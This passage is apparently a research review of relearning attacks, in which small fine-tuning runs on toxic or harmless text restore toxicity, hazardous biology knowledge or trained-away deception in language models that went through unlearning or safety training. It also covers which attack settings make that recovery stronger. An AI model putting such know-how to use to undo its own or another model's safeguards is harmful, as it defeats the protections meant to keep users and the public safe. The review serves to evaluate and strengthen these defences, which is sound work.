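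The attack also used only one learning rate for each model. *Distance Is Not Enough*, a 2026 study of models that had unlearned particular texts, reports that an attack with too low a learning rate recovered nothing and one with too high a rate wrecked the model. Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, could also have either effect. The toxicity results therefore show what ten examples did under one reasonable setting. A determined attacker would try several settings and keep the most toxic model, so the scores in the table are closer to a minimum than to a worst case.

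No independent replication of the attack on toxicity seems to have appeared by early December 2026. An earlier experiment by Lee and colleagues gives some outside support for one of the starting points. In it, GPT-2 Medium scored 0.208 on the challenge prompts after DPO, fairly close to the 0.224 in the table. The match is only approximate because Perspective is updated without notice, and it is not evidence of what happens after an attack.

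### Larger models

The closest test of a larger model on toxicity itself comes from an older paper, *Representation Noising*. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) attacked Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, by fine-tuning it for four epochs on 351 highly toxic continuations from RealToxicityPrompts. The average toxicity of its output, as scored by Perspective, rose from 0.24 to 0.40 at the lowest of three learning rates, and to 0.74 and 0.71 at the higher two.

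This attack targeted safety training, which is meant to make a model behave well but is not claimed to remove its ability to behave badly. Rosati and colleagues also applied gradient ascent, an unlearning method, to the same model before attacking it. This lowered the initial score to 0.05. After the attack, the score was 0.12, 0.44 and 0.76 at the three learning rates. Compared with the chat model under the same attack, gradient ascent helped at the two lower rates but made no useful difference at the highest.

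With hundreds of examples, it becomes even harder to tell whether a model is recovering old behaviour or learning it anew. In a separate experiment, Rosati and colleagues took a Llama network with random weights, which had no prior training, and fine-tuned it on harmful questions and answers. After 1,000 examples, a classifier's average harmfulness score for its output had risen from zero to between 0.46 and 0.49. They attributed this to the network imitating the text it had just seen. Imitation is a less likely explanation when an attack uses only ten examples, which is one good reason to keep relearning attacks small.

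More recently, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) studied a related behaviour in larger models, with between 8 and 16 billion parameters. In *RepSelect*, they used examples from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers with harmfulness labels, to make the models unlearn a tendency to give abusive answers about animals. They measured the probability that a model assigned to harmful answers it had not trained on, so their scores are not comparable with Perspective's. Their attack also used far more training, with ten epochs on 371 new examples, and they recorded the worst result from any epoch.

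Before the attack, several established methods, including NPO and RMU, suppressed harmful answers on Llama-3.1-8B about as well as the paper's new method. Fine-tuning then completely reversed the effect of the established methods. Sondej and colleagues had tuned every method's settings for the best results after the attack, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the reversal. They also fine-tuned the original Llama and concluded from its behaviour that its harmful tendency had been largely suppressed even before unlearning. The score before unlearning therefore understates how harmful such a model can be, and an attack can exceed that score without teaching the model anything new.

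## Fine-tuning on harmless examples

In the main experiments, fine-tuning on nontoxic text brought back almost none of the toxicity. By contrast, ten harmless examples can restore most of a model's unlearned knowledge, and chat models often become more toxic after ordinary fine-tuning. The choice of text probably explains part of the difference, because the attack on toxicity reused the nontoxic continuations from the unlearning.

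### Scores after nontoxic fine-tuning

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues ran this attack with the same learning rates and number of epochs as the one that used toxic text. Each cell gives the average toxicity score before and after the attack.

| Model and test set | REPO | NPO | DPO | RMU | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, PairToxicity | 0.116 → 0.119 | 0.143 → 0.148 | 0.144 → 0.148 | 0.215 → 0.204 | 0.120 → 0.124 |
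| GPT-2 Medium, RealToxicity | 0.206 → 0.207 | 0.230 → 0.245 | 0.224 → 0.237 | 0.363 → 0.362 | 0.332 → 0.314 |
| Gemma-2B, PairToxicity | 0.083 → 0.089 | 0.247 → 0.249 | 0.146 → 0.169 | 0.206 → 0.212 | 0.160 → 0.162 |
| Gemma-2B, RealToxicity | 0.215 → 0.216 | 0.439 → 0.453 | 0.244 → 0.304 | 0.356 → 0.344 | 0.412 → 0.421 |

Apart from DPO on Gemma-2B, no score rose by more than 0.015, and the largest change was a fall, from 0.332 to 0.314 with circuit breakers. Any one of these changes could easily be chance, but fourteen of these eighteen scores rose, which is more than chance alone would usually produce, so there may be a real rise that is too small to matter.

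DPO on Gemma-2B may be an exception, but its figures are doubtful. Its RealToxicity score rises from 0.244 to 0.304, yet the paper gives the same two scores for this model, 0.169 and 0.304, after fine-tuning on toxic text. Two different attacks are unlikely to match to three decimal places on both test sets, so one pair of figures may be a copying error, and the paper doesn't show which.

The size of the attack set is also uncertain. The main text gives 1,000 nontoxic examples and the appendix gives 100. The smaller number seems more likely, because the same passage of the appendix describes further tests on GPT-2 Small with 100 to 500 examples. Either number is at least ten times the size of the toxic set. Ten toxic examples at the same learning rates had made most of the models clearly more toxic, so the fine-tuning was strong enough to change their behaviour.

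### Harmless data restores unlearned knowledge

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, had earlier run the same kind of attack on hazardous knowledge. They used versions of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, that had unlearned dangerous biology through RMU, NPO or DPO. Their test has 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions, so random guessing would get about 25 per cent right.

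| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | After ten harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.0% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |

The original model scored 64.4 per cent, so fine-tuning on ten general biology examples from the retain set restored between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the lost accuracy. A thousand examples restored all of it for every method. Calculated the same way, fine-tuning on nontoxic text restored only about a twentieth of the toxicity that DPO and NPO had removed from GPT-2 Medium on RealToxicity.

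Hu and colleagues obtained similar results with public information. They collected online articles related to 15 hazardous questions, used a GPT model to turn them into paragraphs of general background, and made sure the paragraphs did not directly answer any test question. A language model then rated Zephyr's answers from 1 to 10. The average rating was 5.92 before unlearning, 1.27 after unlearning with gradient ascent, and 6.2 after fine-tuning on the background paragraphs. In another experiment, a Llama model memorised an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and then unlearned it. Fine-tuning on generic facts about the characters raised the overlap between its completions and the real text from 0.19 to 0.78. The original model had scored 0.84.

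The researchers also tested how closely the harmless text has to relate to the forgotten material. They trained a Llama model to memorise lists of first names in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony", and then made it unlearn them. Fine-tuning on English text that stopped at "Anthony" brought the pair back in all the tests. Fine-tuning on women's names brought it back in 20 per cent of tests, and on gibberish in 9 per cent.

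*Rethinking Benign Relearning* finds that the form of the fine-tuning data matters more than its topic. The evidence comes mainly from a model that was trained on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, made to unlearn ten of them, and then tested on those ten authors' full names. Fine-tuning on questions about other authors' full names, worded much like the test questions, restored up to 80 per cent of the forgotten names in one comparison. Fine-tuning on other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born, restored none, even though the questions included their names. A model never trained on the ten authors recovered no names after fine-tuning on either set, so the fine-tuning data cannot have supplied the restored names.

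This seems to happen because unlearning mainly suppressed the stock phrase that opens each answer ("The full name of the author is"). When the researchers added the phrase to the prompt, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on other authors' names restores the phrase, and the model then produces the forgotten names too.

This leaves open how unrelated the harmless text can be. In the same paper's test on Harry Potter trivia, placeholder Latin restored about as much knowledge as passages about the characters did. But gibberish restored little in Hu and colleagues' experiment with first names.

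### Why the toxicity stayed low

All five detoxification methods had already used nontoxic continuations from PairToxicity. For example, the attack on an NPO model continues the retain-set half of its training. After thousands of updates, the models had little left to learn from these continuations. GPT-2 had even less to learn because it had generated them itself.

The nontoxic text may also reduce toxicity. In the control experiment with the original GPT-2 Small, training on the nontoxic continuations alone lowered the toxicity score from 0.282 to 0.237 on PairToxicity and from 0.512 to 0.445 on RealToxicity. That training was probably much longer than the attack, so the effect would be weaker in the attack but would still counter a return of toxicity.

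Earlier training on the retain set does not always prevent relearning, though. Łucki and colleagues included retain questions in their DPO and NPO training, yet fine-tuning on ten such questions still restored most of the hazardous knowledge. Some image classifiers also relearn forgotten pictures after fine-tuning on retain data alone.

The format of the questions may explain part of this result. DPO had trained Zephyr to refuse hazardous multiple-choice questions, and the attack then fine-tuned it on ten harmless questions in the same format with their correct answers. This may have been enough to make it answer such questions again, whatever their subject. The format cannot explain the recovery with RMU, because the researchers fine-tuned that model on ordinary biology texts and used no multiple-choice questions.

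Łucki and colleagues may also have used a stronger attack. Their LoRA learning rate was 0.0002, four times the rate in the LoRA attack on Gemma-2B. Ten toxic examples could change the detoxified models at the lower rate, but text that the models already predict well produces smaller updates. A higher rate might have brought back some toxicity, but nobody seems to have tried it.

A more basic difference is that the biology test measures knowledge of facts, whereas toxicity is a tendency. A passage on general biology neither supports nor contradicts the answer to a question about a dangerous virus, so if fine-tuning on it weakens whatever was hiding the answer, the answer can come back. A nontoxic continuation, however, is an example of the opposite of toxic behaviour. Making a bland ending to a sentence more probable lowers the total probability of all other endings, including the abusive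 ones. Even if the fine-tuning weakened the suppression of toxicity, it would also train the model to write something else. Abuse is also too varied to depend on a single stock phrase that harmless sentences could restore.

This is a plausible explanation of the toxicity results, but in chat models, harmless text often does revive bad tendencies.

### Recovery through unrelated learning

Harvey and Stone (1996), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, found that small neural networks often recover lost associations while they learn unrelated ones. This gives us reason to expect at least a little toxicity to return when the harmless text is new to the model. They explained the recovery geometrically, treating a network's *n* weights as the coordinates of a point in *n*-dimensional space.

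Let *A* be the point at which the network has learned its first task. Forgetting moves the network to a point *B*, at distance *r* from *A*. Training on an unrelated task then moves it towards a point *C*, at distance *d* from *A*. If the line from *B* to *C* passes through the sphere of radius *r* around *A*, the network at first moves closer to *A* and should get better at the first task.

When *C* is outside the sphere, the line misses the interior only if *B* lies on the part of the surface that faces *C*. For a random *B*, the probability of this is

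∫₀^θ sinⁿ⁻²(φ) dφ / ∫₀^π sinⁿ⁻²(φ) dφ, where cos θ = *r*/*d*.

For any fixed ratio of *r* to *d*, this probability approaches zero as *n* grows. In a network with many weights, almost any unrelated training should therefore improve performance on the old task at first.

The effect was weaker in practice. Harvey and Stone taught a network 100 pairs of binary patterns, trained it on five new pairs until it had partly forgotten them, and then trained it on another five. After one epoch of this last stage, performance on the original 100 had improved in 63 per cent of 380 runs. After the fifth epoch, it was improved in fewer than half. When they used random noise to cause the forgetting instead, performance improved at first in 65 per cent of runs, and the share stayed above half for all 50 epochs.

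The geometric argument depends on *C* being unrelated to *A* and *B*. Nontoxic continuations don't meet that condition, because unlearning had already moved the models towards weights that suit this kind of text. Unrelated text would meet it better. Unlearning is also closer to forgetting through new training than to random noise, so any return of toxic behaviour might be brief, and a single score after three epochs could miss it.

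### Chat models become more toxic

In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) fine-tuned six small chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft on harmless data with no special connection to the models' safety training. They used Dolly, a collection of 15,000 ordinary instructions with responses, and trained for one epoch with LoRA. They then gave the models 2,400 prompts: 1,000 sampled at random from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 from the most toxic prompts in that dataset, and 400 about race, gender, age and religion.

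The table gives the percentage of outputs that a classifier scored above 0.5 for toxicity. The classifier detects abuse of ethnic, religious and other groups, so these figures are not comparable with Perspective scores. Microsoft has not released base versions of the Phi models.

| Model | Base version | Chat version | Chat version after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
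| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Five of the six models became more toxic. The exception, Llama-2, was the most toxic chat model to begin with, and its small drop in toxicity may be due to chance.

Hawkins and colleagues also tested models that other people had fine-tuned and published. A version of Gemma-2B for customer support produced toxic text in 2.4 per cent of cases, compared with 1.1 per cent for Google's chat model. A German version of Llama-3.1 scored about the same as Meta's, at 4.0 per cent. None of the fine-tuned versions came with safety test results.

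They suggested two explanations for the effect of Dolly but did not test them. The models may forget their safety training, which should move their toxicity back towards that of the base versions. Or they may learn to imitate the new data, in which case models trained on the same data should become about equally toxic. The figures fit the second explanation slightly better. Toxicity ranged from 0.6 to 6.3 per cent in the chat models but only from 5.8 to 8.8 per cent after fine-tuning on Dolly, and Gemma-2B ended up well above its base version, which forgetting alone would not explain. However, the base versions also have fairly similar toxicity, so the two explanations predict results that are hard to distinguish.

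Chat models behave well partly because they tend to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on harmless examples seems to weaken that tendency. *DataShield* (2026) compared chat models before and after such fine-tuning and found that their hidden states still clearly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones afterwards, but the models were more inclined to comply. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also found that one epoch of fine-tuning on Dolly made Llama and Qwen chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters substantially more likely to answer harmful requests.

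The models in the main toxicity experiments, GPT-2 and the base version of Gemma-2B, have no tendency to refuse requests that fine-tuning could weaken. They continue whatever text they receive, and unlearning on PairToxicity changed which continuations are likely without teaching them to refuse. But most of Hawkins and colleagues' prompts were unfinished sentences, not requests, so weaker refusal is unlikely to fully explain the rise in toxicity.

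Both studies tested Gemma-2B. Fine-tuning on Dolly raised the toxicity of Google's chat version eightfold, while fine-tuning on nontoxic text barely changed that of the base version after unlearning with REPO. This does not show that REPO is more durable than Google's safety training, because the chat version was fine-tuned on far more data, of a kind not used to test REPO.

### A fairer test

A fairer test would fine-tune the detoxified models on harmless text that was not used in the unlearning. WikiText is one candidate. Łucki and colleagues included it in their attack because it has little to do with hazardous knowledge. It is less independent here because the PairToxicity prompts are sentences from WikiText-2, but the rest of each article would still be human-written text that the unlearning had not used.

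Ordinary instruction data such as Dolly would be more informative. It resembles what a company might use to adapt a model, and fine-tuning on it would show whether the rise in chat models also occurs in models that never learned to refuse. Polite forum posts would be a third choice. If shared form matters for toxicity as it does for facts, posts from the same kinds of discussion as the original abuse should be the most likely to revive it. Researchers would first have to screen all of this material for toxicity.

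As with the toxic examples, they would need to fine-tune the original models on the same text as a control. Scoring the models at several points during fine-tuning would also help, because in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* the recovery of unlearned knowledge sometimes peaked partway through and then declined.

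## How much data and training the return takes

Training on ten toxic texts makes most detoxified models more toxic, but the number of texts poorly predicts how strong an attack is. The learning rate, the optimiser and the number of weight updates matter at least as much, and changing them can change which of two unlearning methods appears more durable.

### Examples, updates and computing

Toxicity can return quickly in the sense that it takes few examples, few weight updates or little computing, and an attack can be low on one of these and high on another. Fine-tuning on *n* examples for *E* epochs with batch size *b* takes *E* × ⌈*n*/*b*⌉ updates, where the brackets mean rounding up. The attack by Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues used ten toxic texts for three epochs, so it took from 3 to 30 updates, depending on its unreported batch size.

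The difference matters because Adam and its variant AdamW, the usual optimisers for language models, rescale the gradients so that each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, even if its gradient is small. At the learning rate of 0.00001 used in the attack on GPT-2 Medium, thirty updates could move a weight by about 0.0003, and three updates by about 0.00003.

In a controlled experiment in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a memorised secret that researchers had suppressed returned after one to three gradient steps on the secret itself, depending on which part of the model they had edited. A toxic tendency is much broader than one secret and may take longer to return.

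An attack can also use few examples but many updates. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports an attack on unlearned knowledge that used at most 50 examples and up to 1,000 updates. A model treated with a version of NPO took 290 updates to reach 90 per cent recovery, and one treated with the paper's own method took 820.

Computing power is an attacker's smallest obstacle. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. GPT-2 Medium has about 355 million parameters, so if each text and its prompt total 50 tokens, three passes over ten texts take about 3 trillion operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in less than a second. Larger attacks still need little computing. *Distance Is Not Enough* gives about 30 minutes for its shortest attack on a model with a billion parameters, and over an hour for one with 14 billion. An attacker with enough computing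 power for thirty updates therefore almost certainly has enough for three thousand.

### From ten to fifty toxic texts

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also varied the size of the attack on GPT-2 Small. They used 10 to 50 toxic texts in steps of 10, or 100 to 500 nontoxic texts in steps of 100, and averaged three runs at each size. They report that REPO consistently outperformed DPO and NPO, but do not discuss how steeply toxicity rose as they added texts.

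REPO's lead therefore does not depend on which ten examples are used, though part of it existed before the attack, as it did on GPT-2 Medium.

The missing batch size also makes the curves harder to interpret. If the attack used the same batch size as the unlearning, which was 128 for GPT-2 Small, ten or fifty texts would fit into a single batch, and every attack with toxic texts would have made three updates. The curves would show the effect of more varied examples. With a batch size of one, the number of updates would grow from 30 with ten texts to 150 with fifty, and the curves would combine the effects of more data and longer training. Fifty texts are only 0.2 per cent of the forget set. Łucki and colleagues used up to a thousand examples in their attacks to recover hazardous knowledge.

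### Models that withstand ten examples

Tang and Khanna show that a test with ten examples can be misleading. In their experiments on deception, each example paired a question that pressured the model to please the user or play a role with a deceptive answer. They trained on each pair once, with a batch size of one, so ten pairs meant ten updates. They then measured how often each model deceived on other questions, using 273 for QwQ and 103 for the DeepSeek model.

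Some of the models had gone through ordinary unlearning, and others had also been hardened. Each hardening step simulated sixteen updates by an attacker, then adjusted the model to answer honestly even after those updates. After training on ten deceptive pairs, two hardened versions of QwQ deceived on only 4.0 and 3.7 per cent of questions. After twenty-five pairs, they deceived on 85.7 and 83.2 per cent, more than the original model's 71.1 per cent.

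An unhardened QwQ model behaved in much the same way. Tang and Khanna had used a LoRA adapter to make the model unlearn deception. When they attacked the model with this adapter still separate from the weights, deception rose to 65.2 per cent after ten pairs. They then merged the adapter into the weights, as a developer would before releasing the model, and attacked the result with a new adapter. In two runs, deception was only 2.2 and 3.3 per cent after ten pairs, but it was 88.3 per cent after twenty-five. A likely reason is that one of the two matrices in a new LoRA adapter normally starts at zero, so the first few updates have little effect. A developer who tested the merged model with only ten pairs would have wrongly concluded that it was robust, even though it had not been hardened.

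The choice of examples contributed to the sudden change. Most of the test questions involved flattery, but only 3 of the first 10 pairs for QwQ did, compared with 18 of the first 25. The choice of examples cannot fully explain the results for the hardened models, because they also withstood 10 pairs that all involved flattery.

A higher learning rate did about as much damage as more examples. The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers from the hardened models after different attacks, ordered by the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. With an optimiser like Adam, this product roughly limits how far a weight can move.

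| Updates | Learning rate | Product | QwQ | DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 3.3% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 0.00003 | 0.0003 | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 4.0% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.0020 | 11.0% | 12.6% |
| 25 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 85.7% | 24.3% |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.0030 | 72.9% | 49.5% |
| 50 | 0.0001 | 0.0050 | – | 67.0% |

Deception almost always rises with the product, whether the attacker adds examples or raises the rate. The product is only a rough guide because it doesn't reflect what the examples contain. When Tang and Khanna fine-tuned unhardened models for 100 steps on honest answers to related questions, deception stayed at 2.2 per cent in QwQ and 5.8 per cent in the DeepSeek model. Training on nontoxic text likewise restored very little toxicity.

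Training on more deceptive pairs does not always restore more deception. The unhardened DeepSeek model deceived on 82.5 per cent of questions after training on ten pairs, but on only 56.3 per cent after twenty-five. To find the worst case, a researcher has to test several training set sizes and report the highest deception rate.

These percentages won't carry over to toxicity, which Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues measured in much smaller models, using an average score instead of a rate. But a small rise after ten examples doesn't guarantee a small rise after twenty-five. This is especially concerning for Gemma-2B, because the attack on it used LoRA at half of Tang and Khanna's standard learning rate. If the attack trained a new adapter, the rises with REPO and DPO may have been small partly because the adapter was slow to start learning. REPO still led on GPT-2 Small after training on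 fifty toxic texts, but there is no such test on Gemma-2B.

### Attack settings can change the ranking

*Distance Is Not Enough* tested a wider range of settings on a Llama model with a billion parameters. The model had learned facts about 200 invented authors and then unlearned a tenth of them. The researchers measured extraction strength, which is 1 minus the fraction of an answer they had to supply before the model completed the rest exactly. A score near 1 means the model reproduces the answer almost unaided.

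The table compares two unlearning methods with a retrained model. All attacks used the forget and retain sets together and ran for one epoch unless the table gives another number.

| Attack | Retrained model | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 |
| AdamW, rate 0.000005 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 |
| AdamW, rate 0.00001 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 |
| AdamW, rate 0.00002 | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 |
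| AdamW, rate 0.00005 | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 |
| AdamW, rate 0.0001 | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| Plain SGD, rate 0.0001 | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.091 |
| Adagrad, rate 0.0001 | 0.083 | 0.597 | 0.208 |
| AdamW, rate 0.00001, 3 epochs | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 |
| AdamW, rate 0.00001, 10 epochs | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 |

RMU looks more durable than NPO at the lowest learning rate, but far less durable at twice that rate. The two methods tie at the highest rate, but only because the attack damaged both models so badly that they also lost much of what they were supposed to keep.

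Relearning with plain SGD (stochastic gradient descent) restored nothing for any method. SGD multiplies the gradient by the learning rate without rescaling it, so small gradients produce tiny updates, and a rate that is high for AdamW can be much too low for SGD. The researchers compared the optimisers only at a rate of 0.0001, so SGD might have worked at a higher one. The toxicity paper does not name its optimiser, but it was probably AdamW or something similar, because training on ten texts at a rate of 0.00001 clearly changed GPT-2 Medium.

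Longer training always restored more, but it also taught the retrained model facts it had never seen. That model scored 0.365 after ten epochs, which must come from new learning, so a long attack needs a control trained for the same length of time.

Training on the retain and forget sets together also raised scores more than training on either alone. At a learning rate of 0.00001, NPO's score rose from 0.085 to 0.097 after training on the retain set, 0.093 on the forget set and 0.137 on both. The difference was much larger for RMU on a model with 3 billion parameters, where the score rose from 0.034 to 0.058, 0.075 and 0.810 respectively. The combined attack and the forget-only attack each showed the model every forget example only once, so the extra recovery must come from the retain examples or the longer training run they allowed.

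Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues attacked with toxic or nontoxic texts but never with a mixture. A mixture might be stronger, as it was for facts, or the nontoxic texts might counteract the toxic ones. *Distance Is Not Enough* also treats a setting as uninformative unless it raises at least one method's score by 0.10 or more. Perspective scores are on a different scale, but the same reasoning applies to the nontoxic attacks on toxicity, because an attack that restores almost nothing for any method is little help in ranking the methods.

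Researchers have two main ways to deal with this sensitivity. One is to fix the attack and describe it fully. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses 50 documents from the forget set, five epochs, a batch size of four and a learning rate of 0.00001. The attack uses little data and training so that the result reflects how easily knowledge returns. The paper draws conclusions only about how the methods rank at that budget, a necessary restriction because RMU and NPO swap ranks in the table.

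The other approach is to keep strengthening the attack. Following research on adversarial attacks, *A Few Steps Further* (2026) recommends checking that doubling the number of steps no longer helps the attacker, because few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. It also cites earlier work in which changing the random seed, learning-rate schedule or prompt template overturned conclusions about two published defences, including *Representation Noising*. This second approach is the better guide to security, because an attacker has no reason to stop at the limit a tester chose. The first is still useful for comparing how deeply different methods change a model.

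### Measures of speed

A score at the end of an attack does not show how quickly the model got there. The early tests on image classifiers counted the epochs until a model had relearned the forget set, which the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) calls relearn time. Some models regain most of their accuracy quickly but take very long over the last part. Chundawat and colleagues therefore stop counting once accuracy is within a chosen margin of the original model's, and divide the result by the time that a retrained model needs:

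AIN = *r*(*M*ᵤ) / *r*(*M*ₛ),

where *r* is the relearn time, *M*ᵤ the unlearned model and *M*ₛ the retrained one. A value of this "anamnesis index" near 1 means that the unlearned model has no head start. The index is hard to apply to the toxicity experiments, because they have no retrained model.

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure the whole course of relearning instead of the time to a threshold. Their relearning convergence delay is

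RCD = ∫₀^∞ [Φ(θₜ) − Φ(θ*)] d*t*,

where Φ is the error on the forget set, θₜ the weights after training on that set for time *t*, and θ* the weights once training has converged. In practice, they add up the difference over a fixed number of steps. The result is the area between the falling error curve and its final level, so a larger delay means slower relearning or a higher starting error.

A larger starting gap and slower relearning are easy to confuse as causes of a longer delay. If the error falls exponentially from a starting gap *g* with time constant τ, the delay is *g* × τ, so doubling the gap has the same effect as halving the speed. In the toxicity experiments, GPT-2 Small's perplexity on toxic text was about 2,080 after RMU and 71 after REPO. If the error is the average loss per token, RMU would start ln(2,080/71) ≈ 3.4 higher than REPO. RMU could therefore have the longer delay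 simply because it left the model writing gibberish.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) avoids this by rescaling each model's recovery. If *p*ₜ is the probability of the forgotten answers at a given point in the attack, then

*y*ₜ = (*p*ₜ − *p*₀) / (*p*_FT − *p*₀),

where *p*₀ is the probability before the attack and *p*_FT the probability before unlearning. The measure, called recovery AUC, is the average height of this curve over checks after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. Each interval between checks counts equally, so the first step has as much weight as the last 32, and a model that recovers at once gets a much worse score than one that recovers late.

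Even a good measure of relearning speed depends on the optimiser. Tran and Woo designed their unlearning method to delay relearning under plain gradient descent, and it did so for image classifiers. When they relearned unwanted images in Stable Diffusion, an image generator, they had to use Adam, and adding their method's components to existing unlearning methods shortened the delay by up to about 5 per cent.

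Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues report toxicity only before and after each attack, so their results do not allow any of these calculations.

### Longer training before the attack

Experiments on other behaviours suggest that more detoxification can speed up the return of toxic behaviour. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers. They then fine-tuned the models on between 100 and 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models that had seen more positive or safe examples scored better at first, but their scores fell faster after a little of the opposite training and ended up lower than those of models that had seen fewer. The decline then slowed and levelled off.

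Tang and Khanna similarly found that unlearning was slightly easier to reverse when QwQ was trained for a full pass over its forget set instead of 500 steps. After ten pairs, the deception rate was 72.9 per cent with the full pass and 65.2 per cent with 500 steps.

Ji and colleagues attribute the reversion to differences in dataset size. In their mathematical model, further training changes a language model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. A safety dataset with a thousandth as much text as the pretraining data would lose its influence about a thousand times as fast. The derivation treats a language model as a program that compresses all its data together, so it leaves out the order of training, which is central to a relearning attack.

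*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) derives a similar pattern of fast and slow recovery from the hidden states. It considers the separate directions in which these states vary and simplifies the training to a linear process. The fraction of the original state recovered along a direction after *T* steps is then about

1 − exp(−*c*σ²*T*),

where σ² is the variance along that direction and *c* is a constant. A direction with a tenth of the variance takes ten times as many steps to recover. If unlearning mainly changed the directions with the most variance, an attack could reverse most of its effect within a few steps.

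Ji and colleagues also found that models reverted faster as they grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and as their pretraining increased from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. They tested ordinary fine-tuning rather than unlearning, so the trend may not hold for a method like REPO. If it does, toxicity would return faster in a large modern model than it did in GPT-2 and Gemma-2B.

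## Why toxic behaviour stays recoverable

DPO made GPT-2 Medium much less toxic but left the parts of the model that promote abusive words almost unchanged. Instead, it made many tiny changes across the network that together keep those parts less active. Later studies of larger models found that this suppression involves far more of the network than the first account suggested. Related work on unlearned facts also points to suppression more often than removal.

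### How GPT-2 produces toxic words

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers. Each has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to each token's hidden state, a list of 1,024 numbers that passes through the layers. After the last layer, the model compares the hidden state with a vector for every token in its vocabulary and gives better matches a higher probability of being the next token.

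The output of a feed-forward part is a sum:

FF(**x**) = Σᵢ σ(**x** · **k**ᵢ) **v**ᵢ,

where **x** is the hidden state, **k**ᵢ a key vector and **v**ᵢ a value vector. The activation function σ passes large positive numbers through almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values at or just below zero. Each layer has 4,096 of these key-value pairs, or neurons. The key vector determines how strongly the neuron responds to the current text, and the value vector is what the neuron then adds to the hidden state.

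A value vector makes some tokens more likely and others less. If a neuron adds *m***v** to the hidden state, it multiplies the weight of a token with vector **e** by exp(*m* **e** · **v**) before the model rescales the weights into probabilities. Researchers can therefore find which tokens a neuron promotes by comparing its value vector with the vector of every token in the vocabulary.

Lee and colleagues looked for toxic neurons with the linear probe they used to build PairToxicity. The probe is a direction in the space of hidden states, so they compared it with each value vector by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They selected the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe. Some of these mainly promote swear words, others mainly promote sexual terms, and one promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

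To check that these vectors contribute to abusive text, they subtracted one of them from the last layer's hidden state while GPT-2 continued the RealToxicity prompts. Subtracting a single layer-19 value vector lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only slightly, from 21.7 to between 23 and 24.

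### What DPO changed

Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on about 6,000 pairs, which lowered its toxicity score to 0.208. The toxic value vectors barely changed in length or direction. Every parameter, including the toxic neurons' keys and values, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original.

However, the toxic neurons did respond less strongly. A neuron responds when the hidden state points in roughly the same direction as its key. The keys had not changed, so the hidden states must have moved. Lee and colleagues compared the two models on the same prompts and found that DPO had shifted the hidden states in a consistent direction, away from the region where the toxic neurons respond. They call this shift an offset.

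The offset comes from small changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors moved in the opposite direction to the offset, but they still add to it because most neurons are inactive at any moment, and GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a value slightly below zero. Multiplying the change in a value vector by this small negative number reverses the change's direction. Thousands of inactive neurons can therefore each add a little to the offset. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO spreads small changes across many vectors because its objective discourages departures from the original model.

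If the toxic neurons were intact, making them respond more readily should bring the abuse back. Lee and colleagues strengthened seven existing key vectors in the detoxified model, without any training. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, close to the original 0.453, and perplexity did not change. This is good evidence that the ability to write abuse had survived. It is weaker evidence of how DPO had suppressed that ability, because the same change might also make the original GPT-2 more toxic.

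### What a thin offset implies for fine-tuning

Lee and colleagues did not run a relearning attack, so any link between the offset and fine-tuning is an inference. If detoxification consists of many tiny changes, a few updates in roughly the opposite direction should be able to cancel much of it. The later attack with ten toxic texts brought back part of the toxicity that DPO had removed, which fits this explanation.

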